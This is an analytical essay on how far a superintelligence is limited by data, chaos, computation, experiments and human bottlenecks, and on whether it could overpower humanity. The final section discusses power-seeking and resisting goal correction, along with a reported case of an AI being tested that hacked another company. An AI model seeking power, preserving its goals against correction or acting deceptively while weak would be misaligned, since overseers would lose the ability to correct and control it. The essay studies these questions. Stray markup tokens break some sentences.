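A superintelligence would need some information to apply its skill to, and people disagree about how little would be enough. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky argued that it would need very little. In the story, people on Earth receive a signal at one bit per second. After about five hours the signal approximately repeats itself, and by comparing groups of bits they infer that it is a picture, arriving row by row. *That Alien Message the animation*, an adaptation that Yudkowsky reviewed, follows the story to its end, where the senders turn out to be less intelligent than we are and to be running our world as a simulation. The humans in the story stand for an AI that thinks far better than its makers.

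*[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* summarises the story's underlying claim that Einstein used evidence more efficiently than other physicists, but was still extremely inefficient in absolute terms. On this view, a large enough team could work out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. Yudkowsky went further in the story's best-known passage, writing that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

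Simple arithmetic makes this more plausible. One bit of evidence can at best halve the number of equally likely theories, so 20 bits could pick out one theory from about a million. A single webcam frame contains millions of bits. Many are redundant, since most of the picture is the same wall behind the apple, but people clearly overlook much of what they see.

### Three frames of an apple

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the blogger titotal examined the passage and called it wrong, or at least misleading. Titotal takes it to mean that the machine sees three frames and has no other information. A great many theories fit so little data.

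Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and the apple starts to fall at the first frame. It has dropped about half a centimetre by the second frame and 2.2 centimetres by the third. These distances fit a constant acceleration, but infinitely many other curves pass through the same three points. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, so over 2.2 centimetres their predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. A pixel might cover a millimetre, so no mind could tell from these frames which theory was right.

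The machine would have to choose by simplicity, and Newton's law is much shorter to write down and easier to compute than Einstein's theory. A mind that already knew quantum field theory might favour Einstein's, because quantum field theory leaves little choice about how a weak gravitational force can behave. But it would have needed evidence for quantum field theory first, and a falling apple provides hardly any.

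Yudkowsky's claim is literally correct, because he said only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses. He is probably also right that a better mind would learn much more than we do from the same observations. But titotal is right that having a theory on a list is very different from knowing it is true. Engineers had to correct satellite navigation for general relativity, and they could not have worked out the correction from a long list of theories that fitted the observations of the apple equally well.

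Even the best possible learner needs data. The ideal agent AIXI forms its expectations by Solomonoff induction. According to Genewein and colleagues, no other method makes fewer mistakes on average across all computable worlds. But AIXI would still have to wait for observations that distinguish between rival theories.

A real superintelligence would start with the knowledge and evidence people have already collected. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that in the physical sciences it would soon need new experiments. Archimedes was probably as brilliant as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he had no algebraic notation, no calculus and no measurements of the speed of light. Luuk also points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, in 1964 but did not detect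 it until 2012.

The Higgs boson is a good example for both sides. Theorists predicted it in 1964, 48 years before experiments confirmed it, by reasoning from what physicists already knew. But nobody in 1964 could be sure they were right, and experiments have failed to find many other particles that able theorists predicted. A greater mind might make fewer wrong predictions, and so need fewer experiments, but still need some.

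### Why better measurements buy so little

Some things are hard to predict even for someone who knows all the relevant laws. AI Impacts uses pinball to explain why a superintelligence would not be omniscient. The ball follows simple laws, but its motion is chaotic, so a tiny error in estimating its starting position soon becomes a large error in predicting where it goes.

A ball travels among round posts 4 centimetres wide, with gaps of 4 centimetres between them. To keep the geometry simple, we treat the ball as a point that hits each post nearly head-on. Someone has measured its position with an error of 0.1 millimetres.

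1. The ball hits the post 0.1 millimetres to one side of the predicted spot.
2. Because the post is round, its surface there faces a slightly different way, by about 0.3 degrees.
3. A bounce doubles that difference, so the ball leaves about 0.6 degrees off course.
4. As it crosses the gap, it drifts another 0.4 millimetres from the predicted path.

The error is now 0.5 millimetres, five times what it was. After the second bounce it is at least 2.5 millimetres, and after the third at least 12.5. After the fourth it is more than 6 centimetres, which is wider than a post, so the prediction no longer shows which post the ball will hit next.

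Suppose a superintelligence measures the starting position a million times more accurately. Its error is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the width of an atom. Nine bounces multiply an error by nearly two million, so the error grows back to 0.1 millimetres in fewer than nine. The superintelligence can therefore predict about 12 bounces, where the original observer could predict three. It could not make its measurement another million times more accurate, because the edge of a steel ball is no sharper than its atoms. Thinking faster would not help either, because the missing information is the ball's exact starting position.

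Chaos limits prediction more than it limits control. A good pinball player cannot foresee the whole game, but only needs to see where the ball is heading in the next second and use the flippers. A superintelligence could similarly steer some chaotic systems by watching them and making frequent small corrections. It would need access to the system and would have to act before the errors grew too large. Averages can also be predictable when single events are not, which is how a casino makes money from roulette.

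### Problems that outgrow the computer

Other problems are hard only because there are too many possibilities to try. Suppose a lock has a row of on-off switches, and only one setting opens it, with no clue as to which. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. A computer that can try 2^50 settings, about a quadrillion, can open any lock with 50 switches. A computer with a million times as much power can open one with 70 switches, 20 more, because a million is about 2^20.

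The benefit of a million-fold increase therefore depends on how fast the cost of a problem grows:

| How the cost grows | What a million times more computing allows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | A problem a million times as large |
| With the square of size | A problem 1,000 times as large |
| Doubles with each element | 20 more elements |
| Multiplies by 30 with each step | About four more steps |

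The last row applies to chess if a program examines every legal move. Heylighen (2026), a systems theorist in Brussels, calculates in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that 60 turns with 30 possible moves each give about 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. He thinks open-ended goals are even harder to analyze. An AI that wanted to remove every obstacle to its plans would have to list them all, from hurricanes to termites, and find a remedy for each. It would also have to consider how the remedies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage, but metal can rust. He concludes that no agent could ever finish, however intelligent it was.

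This shows only that a perfect plan is impossible, and a good one may still be possible. Chess programs beat every human while examining far fewer than 10^88 sequences. Heylighen notes that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^2000 different answers of 500 words, yet language models write useful answers by picking a few likely continuations at a time. Builders deal with termites and rust without a list of everything that could go wrong.

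Genewein and colleagues make the same point about complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. Its limits often describe the worst case, and approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing. A delivery company may be unable to prove that it has found the shortest route through hundreds of towns, but a route 1% longer is nearly as good. Encryption is an important exception, because its designers choose problems that are hard in almost every case, and a key that is 99% correct does not decrypt the message.

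Some of the limits may also be less firm than they look. Many computer scientists believe the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies that the computing time needed to solve certain basic logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among recent work by AI. If one is correct, the time might grow more slowly, for example as 2 to the power of the square root of the size. A million-fold increase in computing would then raise the largest puzzle a machine could solve from 2,500 elements to 4,900, instead of from 50 to 70.

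### Limits that apply to any mind

Genewein and colleagues group the limits on a superintelligence under six headings:

| Limit | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals cannot travel faster than light, and erasing information takes energy |
| Real time | Experiments take as long as they take, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace them |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible |
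| Ignorance | Measurements have finite precision, and some facts are out of view |
| Complexity | Some problems need more computing than anyone could supply |
| Logic | Some mathematical statements have no proof within a given system, and no program can predict whether every other program will stop |

Some of these limits are much further off than others. Physics allows a kilogram of matter to process at most about 10^50 bits a second, while Erdil estimated that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so the physical limit gives little reason to expect AI to stop near our level. Ignorance and the need to wait for events could limit it much sooner. The weather, living organisms, economies and societies may be too complicated to simulate accurately, in which case even a superintelligence would have to observe them as they unfolded.

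Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to draw concrete predictions from the table. It does not show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of two centuries ago. It is unclear whether any of these is possible, though none clearly breaks a law of physics.

Ord instead asks what could stop an AI from improving further. Besides the limits of chips, neural networks and training data, he lists two that would remain even if every engineering problem were solved. One is the limit on what intelligence itself can do. Even the best possible reasoner would have to do experiments, could lose a game that gave its opponent too large an advantage, and might fail to predict chaotic systems or other agents.

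The other is resources. Our Sun is one of roughly 200 billion stars in the galaxy. Even if a mind could improve by using more of them, it could not spread faster than light. If it spread at a constant speed, the volume it could reach would grow with the cube of the time, which is much slower than exponential growth. Doubling the time would give it eight times as much space.

Ord points out that people discussing an intelligence explosion sometimes assume, without saying so, that it would continue to the limits of intelligence, and then treat the resulting AI as omniscient or perfectly rational. If the explosion stopped earlier, the AI could be far more intelligent than us and still make mistakes. Different explosions might also stop at different levels, depending on the system that started them.

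### A race between searchers

Luuk used simulations to estimate how much a smarter investigator gains when every idea needs testing. His program gives an agent 100 real hypotheses about a simplified world, usually mixed with a larger number of useless ones. Confirming a hypothesis raises the agent's score and may let it test others that depend on it.

Intelligence is a single number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the most productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking one of them is:

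β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk gives an ordinary agent a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a β of 0.9. If half the hypotheses are productive, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent has an advantage of only 1.7 to 1. If one in 20 is productive, the advantage is 6.2 to 1. As productive hypotheses become rarer, the advantage rises toward a limit of 9 to 1, the ratio of the two values of β.

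Luuk ran each version of the simulation 100 times. A test takes one unit of time in the digital versions and 100 in the physical ones. In some versions, certain tests also require slow outside approval. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the progress it could:

| Version | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
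| Most knowledge available, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge at the start | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge at the start | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

A perfect searcher, with a β of 1, still took 902 units in the physical version without approvals and 9.4 in the digital one. Both totals represent about nine tests that it had to run one after another. If each test lasted a month, the perfect searcher would need nine months, the superintelligent agent about ten, and the ordinary agent more than seven years. Luuk emphasises that no intelligence can remove those nine months, but finishing seven years of research in ten months would still be an enormous advantage.

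The approvals slow the superintelligent agent most, in proportion, because it spends so little time on anything else. In the digital version, they make it take nearly five times as long, and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long. Access to the world can therefore matter more than intelligence, and this is also important in a conflict.

The cap on the speed-up depends on how Luuk defines intelligence. Because β is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so an agent with a β of 0.1 can improve at most tenfold. Luuk also tried an agent with a β of 0.0009, which raised the cap to 1,000, but the largest speed-up he found was about 82. If human scientists had a β of one in a million, the cap would be a million. Nobody knows what their β is, so we cannot use the formula to work out how far a superintelligence could outpace us.

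Greater intelligence in the model also makes agents faster without giving them better ideas, because every agent chooses from the same list of hypotheses and ends with about the same score. Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which could think of things we never would, cannot exist in this model. Luuk acknowledges that his agents do not generalise from one hypothesis to another, look several steps ahead or gain knowledge by reasoning alone.

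He calls the fixed length of each test the model's strongest assumption. A superintelligence might design an experiment that tests many hypotheses at once, or build an instrument that makes later experiments much faster. Luuk replies that people would have to test the new method too, but he accepts that it could save time afterwards and that his simulation leaves this out. Running many experiments in parallel helps less when each depends on the result of the one before.

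The minimum time is more convincing than the cap. It assumes only that some tests depend on earlier ones and that no test can be made arbitrarily short, and it holds for any value of β. Its importance varies by field, since a test of a computer program may take seconds and a drug trial years. Luuk accepts that in purely digital work a large advantage could come with very rapid progress.

### Is there enough to reason about?

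Heylighen expects more reasoning to bring diminishing returns outside fields with fixed rules. Extra computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and proving theorems. He thinks it helps much less with societies, markets or ecosystems, because reliable information about them is limited. Crime statistics, for example, can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but not who will commit which crime at what moment, because nobody has reliable data on the feelings and circumstances that lead to it.

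Heylighen makes a similar argument about recursive self-improvement. An AI that rewrites its own code may run more efficiently, but it learns nothing new about the outside world by doing so. Language models also began with a large stock of knowledge that people had gathered over thousands of years. Heylighen thinks they have now absorbed most of it, so further training on the same material will add less. As initial indications that computing power is not enough, he cites 2026 tests by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, though the agents may soon improve.

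Heylighen's distinction between open and closed worlds is useful, but the supply of information is not fixed. He accepts that neural networks may find patterns that people have missed in existing data, such as the molecular causes of some cancers. An AI could also collect new data with sensors and robots. Heylighen says that no AI could do this on its own, and that it would work best as a joint effort with people. That may be true for now, but his objection is about access to equipment and human help, which greater intelligence might make easier to get.

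Even a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot. Suppose the best human forecaster answers 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a superintelligence answers 65%, the most that unavoidable uncertainty allows any mind. If each bets $1 at even odds on 1,000 such questions, the human can expect to win 600 bets and lose 400, for a profit of $200. The superintelligence can expect a profit of $300, which is 50% more.

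## How fast could it solve human problems?

In the hopeful version of the argument, a superintelligence would soon end disease, poverty and perhaps ageing. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that he expects powerful AI to achieve in 5 to 10 years what human biologists would otherwise have achieved in 50 to 100. He thinks this could include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to draw up the list and that the details will almost certainly be wrong.

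His forecast assumes AI that works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, rather than a million times. This AI is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. A million copies at ten times human speed would do about as much thinking as ten million people, roughly the number of researchers in the world today.

Amodei disagrees both with people who expect such an AI to transform the world within days and with people who expect slow institutions and a shortage of data to make it nearly useless. He suggests asking about what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, much as economists ask how much an extra worker or acre of land adds to output. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for its mice to age similarly gains little from a cleverer director.

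He thinks the returns to intelligence are high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Researchers could also have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes in general.

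Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look. A scientist with one famous discovery attracts money and talented students, which makes a second discovery more likely regardless of the scientist's ability. A connection that looks obvious in hindsight may have been one of thousands that looked equally promising at the time. Still, a mind that had read every paper in biology would probably find some connections that people have missed.

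### Why faster thinking hits a ceiling

A project that mixes thinking with waiting cannot speed up as much as the thinking does. If thinking takes up a share p of the time, and an AI thinks k times as fast as the people it replaces, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

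| Share of time spent thinking | Thought 10 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | A million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Speeding up the thinking a million times instead of a thousand makes little difference in any row. For a ten-year project to go even half a million times as fast, everything except the thinking would have to fit into about five minutes. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if people now spend at least 90% of the time thinking, or if the AI could remove some of the waiting.

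Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, and trials on patients take six of those years. If the other four were spent entirely on thinking, a mind a million times faster would still need six years, so it would finish only 1.7 times as fast. If half of those four years were spent growing cells and dosing animals, it would need eight years.

But the formula assumes that the AI would follow the same steps as people, and a better thinker might be able to skip some. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need many patients to distinguish that from chance. The number they need falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs only about a ninth as many patients, which takes less time to recruit.

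A better thinker might also choose better drugs to test. Suppose a company tests four drugs one after another, each takes six years of trials, and only the fourth works. A mind that picked the fourth drug first would finish in six years instead of 24, without shortening any trial.

Other delays come from rules. In 2020 the American drug regulator held its advisory meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Greater intelligence alone can't shorten a notice period, but a government can. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

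Ageing is the hardest case, because it might take decades to find out whether a treatment lengthens life. Researchers could move much faster if they had a reliable biomarker, such as a blood test that shows within months how quickly someone is ageing. They would first have to establish that a good result on the test means a longer life. Stored blood from people whose later health is known might help, but it could not show that a drug that improves the test result also delays death.

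Amodei thinks developing an effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. If so, a ten-year programme would run ten times as fast, in line with his forecast for biology as a whole.

The formula also leaves out the number of projects that can run at once. A million AI researchers could not make one six-year trial end sooner, but they could plan trials for a thousand diseases at the same time, if there were enough laboratories, doctors and willing patients. This explains why Amodei, in his essay, is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average rate. Ten years, unlike one, leave time for a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

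A cure then has to reach people. Amodei says medicine has a better record here than nuclear power or supersonic flight, since doctors generally use new drugs once they exist. But measles still kills children more than sixty years after the first vaccine. Lack of intelligence is not the main reason, unless we count the ability to persuade parents and organise clinics as intelligence.

### A century in a decade

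In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say they think AI will probably bring a century of technological progress within a decade. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten. People would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and only about 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test.

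Their estimate counts research effort, meaning the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work:

1. The cost of running an AI of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year.
2. The hardware available to run AI grows about 2.5-fold a year.
3. Together these allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while the number of human researchers grows by 4% at most.
4. At some point, probably within two decades, AI does as much research as all the world's human researchers.
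5. Growth then continues. In the conservative case, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year and hardware doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade.
6. A century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow only about 600-fold.

Even the conservative case therefore gives over 16,000 times the growth they need. They calculate that it would bring more than 300 years of progress in ten years.

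Step 4 is a forecast about ability, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If an AI could do only 95% of a researcher's job, people would still have to do the remaining 5%, and Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 20. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that adding copies of an AI increases research effort as adding human researchers does. But they leave out any gain from making each AI smarter than the best humans, which they think could be very large.

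### Ideas get harder to find

The figure of 600 comes from an equation that economists use to describe how research turns into technology:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. As in Ord's equation, λ measures the return on extra researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technology by productivity, or how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They set λ at 0.75, so 100 times as many researchers speed up progress only about 30 times. They set β at 2.4, so each time the level of technology doubles, the same research effort produces less than a fifth as much growth.

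The value of β is based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. They estimated that the world's effective number of researchers grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. One explanation for why the same pace required more researchers is that people find the easy ideas first.

With these values, progressing ten times as fast immediately requires about 21.5 times as much research effort. Ideas would also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort would have to keep growing by 40% a year. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of a little over 600-fold.

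We can use the same equation to estimate the effect of a million-fold rise in research labour. At 4% a year, the number of researchers would take about 350 years to grow a million-fold, and technology would improve at its usual rate during that time. So a million times as much research labour eventually produces about 350 years of ordinary progress, not a million years. If all the extra labour arrived on one day, the equation gives about 230 years of progress in the first year and only about 75 over the next nine years.

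It is hard to believe in 230 years of progress in one year, because nobody could carry out two centuries of experiments in that time. The equation counts research effort and nothing else. MacAskill and Moorhouse know this, and raise the growth in effort they require to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. That is still a thousand times less than the conservative case in their table. (Elsewhere they put the conservative case at ten billion-fold, which doesn't match the table.)

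In a footnote they try a harsher equation, credited to Phil Trammell. In it, researchers start with the work that can be done in parallel, until almost all that remains is waiting for experiments that must happen in order. Each tenfold increase in labour then adds the same amount to the speed of progress. A ten million-fold increase makes progress about 13 times as fast, and a million-fold increase about 11 times. This version also leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They concede that with it added back in, "the case no longer seems clear".

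So the forecast depends heavily on how much good research AI could do while it waits for results. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could do a lot, by spending the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing a single experiment and analysing the data, going back over old results, and replacing some experiments with simulations. Their best example is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that laboratories would have needed about 80 years to determine as many as AlphaFold predicted in one year. But AlphaFold learned from structures that people had spent decades measuring, and a protein's shape doesn't fully explain what the protein does in the body. Few other fields have such a large and tidy collection of past results.

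They also argue that AI could overcome physical shortages by building more factories. If a fully automated factory could build a copy of itself in two years, and three-quarters of such factories were doing so at any time, the number of factories would double about every two and a half years. That is very fast for heavy industry, but it would be much slower than the growth in AI research effort, so for some years there would be far more ideas than equipment to test them.

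Finally, they point out that the overall rate of progress is an average across fields. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, a century of progress in a decade would be possible if mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments moved fast enough. This defends the forecast, but it also means the forecast could come true without the medical advances that most people who look forward to superintelligence want.

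### What AI has done in mathematics

Mathematics should be among the first fields to speed up, because models can train on answers that are clearly right or wrong, and the work needs no patients or laboratories. Mathematicians spend nearly all their working time thinking, so p is close to 100%.

Tests with a fixed list of problems are more useful than announcements of solved problems, because they also show how often AI fails. Several of these tests use problems posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left many hundreds of them, some easy and others central to whole fields. For the test described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two,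 and the other four solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and Astra solved three more problems. The whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems it solved. That may be cheap for results of this quality. But 172 attempts on most of the other problems produced nothing, so more attempts did not make up for what this model lacked.

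Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, a system of AI agents that search for proofs together, has a similar record on longer lists, according to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026). The system also attempted conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences.

| Who tried | Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, fixed budget | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 3% |
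| GPT-6 Astra, all attempts | The same 68 | 5 | 7% |
| Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | The same 68 | 17 | 25% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 3% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 conjectures about sequences | 44 | 9% |

The scores were low partly because Epoch accepted only proofs written in Lean, and translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Astra may have produced good ideas that it could not turn into Lean proofs for $300.

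The third row shows how quickly such results go out of date. When Epoch published the test on 1 September, it described breakthroughs by AI as "real but still fairly uncommon". By the end of October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in OpenAI's October release. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so the improvement may have come from a better model, more spending or both.

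The Riemann hypothesis followed in November, 167 years after it was posed. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports two more claims from early December. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to show that eight smaller copies of any convex solid can always cover it, which settles the three-dimensional case of a 1957 conjecture. Anthropic presented a proof by Claude of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about how much computation certain formulas require. If these claims hold up, mathematics in late 2026 already looks something like the rapid progress that Amodei and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect.

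Even in mathematics, people are now the slow part. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides whether it is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires at least two years of scrutiny before it recognises a solution to a Millennium problem, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* notes. If Claude and Alpöge had spent one minute on the Riemann hypothesis instead of six weeks, the earliest possible date for the prize would have been only six weeks sooner.

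These results also do little for anyone's health or income for now. Many physicists have no practical need for the Yang–Mills proof, because the theory already makes predictions that match their data. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that OpenAI announced on the same day could matter more if it leads to faster ways of solving practical problems, but somebody still has to find them.

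### From more code to more software

Software is a better guide to practical work because developers have used AI heavily for several years and someone has to want the software they produce. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers from the same period who had not taken up the tool would have been a poor comparison because many may have been using AI privately.

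The gains shrank at every stage between writing code and releasing a program. Developers who used all three generations of AI tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes (the 180% rise in coding activity that news reports often quote), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Amdahl's law would give the last figure if writing code was about a quarter of the work behind a release. This fit is rough because 17 times as many lines may not mean 17 times as much useful code.

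Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it with other people's and decide when to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

They then looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen in any. A growing share of the new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may need time to discover them, and the data cannot show which.

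The study has not been peer reviewed, and it leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might help more. It followed developers who chose to adopt AI, perhaps as they were starting a busy period, although the results held up when the researchers ran the same test on tools without AI. A randomised trial that the researchers cite found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, while other studies found gains of 35 to 40%.

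The bottleneck may not be permanent. The oldest tools, which only completed lines of code as people typed, raised releases by 10%. Agents that write and edit whole files alongside a developer raised them by a further 20%. If AI learns to review code as well as people do, the next gain could be much larger, and the slowest step would then be finding people who want the software.

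## Could it overpower human civilisation?

A superintelligence that needs people to run its clinical trials and approve its code also needs them to keep the power on. Many writers still think it could take control of the world. It would need both the ability to win and a motive to try, and each requires separate evidence, just as France's ability to defeat Luxembourg in a war doesn't show that it wants to start one.

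### Would it have a motive?

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that we cannot rely on a machine much more intelligent than us to be wiser and kinder too, as many people expect. According to his orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something that an agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding the means to an end, which is as useful for bad ends as for good ones. A superintelligence could understand human morality in detail without acting on it, and its only aim might be to count the grains of sand on an island.

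Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that we would lose control of a superintelligence assumes general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. A machine with general intelligence could presumably ask whether its goals were worth pursuing. But it would have to judge them by the values it already had, and might see no reason to change them. Planning skill alone might also be enough to defeat us, whether or not the machine questioned its goals.

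A larger gap lies between what is possible and what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that proponents defend the orthogonality thesis as a theoretical possibility, then rely on it as though hostile AI were probable. Heylighen adds that in animals intelligence and values evolved together, because what an animal learns depends on what it needs. Bostrom said that his thesis does not cover how easy it would be to give an AI any particular goal, though he thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That looks less certain now that developers train AI on human writing, which is full of human values.

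The case for a hostile AI therefore also needs the thesis of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal could lead to all of them. If an AI's only aim is to make 32 paperclips, then once it has made them it can use any spare resources to count them again. Each count makes it very slightly more certain of success, so it never has a reason to stop.

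The philosopher David Thorstad divides this thesis into three claims. As Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains, they get steadily harder to defend:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Only the third would be a catastrophe, and Thorstad thinks that the usual arguments show much less. More money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The paperclip maker never stops counting because paperclips are its only goal, but an AI with several goals might decide that none of them justifies taking total power over humanity.

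Proponents reply that training could easily leave out something we care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs faster. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. That is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports that in July 2026 AI that OpenAI was testing went rogue and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

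*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* questions one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. It argues that an agent does not act irrationally by giving up a goal, because it no longer wants what it has stopped pursuing. If that is right, a rational AI need not resist when people try to correct its aims, although it still might.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, offers a partial defence of the thesis. He represents complete ignorance of an agent's goals by choosing them at random, and assumes that the agent always picks the option it expects to serve them best. If one option lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the first is at least as good whatever the goals are. But most real options give different kinds of power, as owning a shipping company and owning a newspaper do, and which is better depends on what the agent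 wants.

Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may tell us little about agents with ordinary opportunities, but more about those with a good chance of near-total control, because absolute power includes nearly everything that their other options offer. An AI's motive to seek power could therefore depend on its ability to gain it, and good behaviour while it was weak would not show how it would behave once it could take control.

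### Gorillas and the route to control

The best-known argument that a superintelligence could overpower us compares humans with gorillas, and appears in both Bostrom's 2014 book and Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on how much forest we clear and how much we spend on protecting them. They are at risk because we are more intelligent and want some of the same land, not because we have any quarrel with them. Russell asks whether humans could keep control of machines more intelligent than we are, when gorillas could not keep control of their own future.

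The comparison with gorillas shows that physical strength is little protection against greater intelligence, but it is less useful for predicting how a conflict with AI would go. A person alone in the forest with no tools would probably lose to a gorilla, and our ancestors needed many thousands of years of shared knowledge to become dangerous to gorillas as a species. An AI could start with all that knowledge, an advantage our ancestors lacked. However, people design AI, test it and supply what it needs to run, while gorillas did nothing similar for the first humans.

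Bostrom's 2014 book describes how an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, in four stages:

1. People do most of the work of making the AI more capable.
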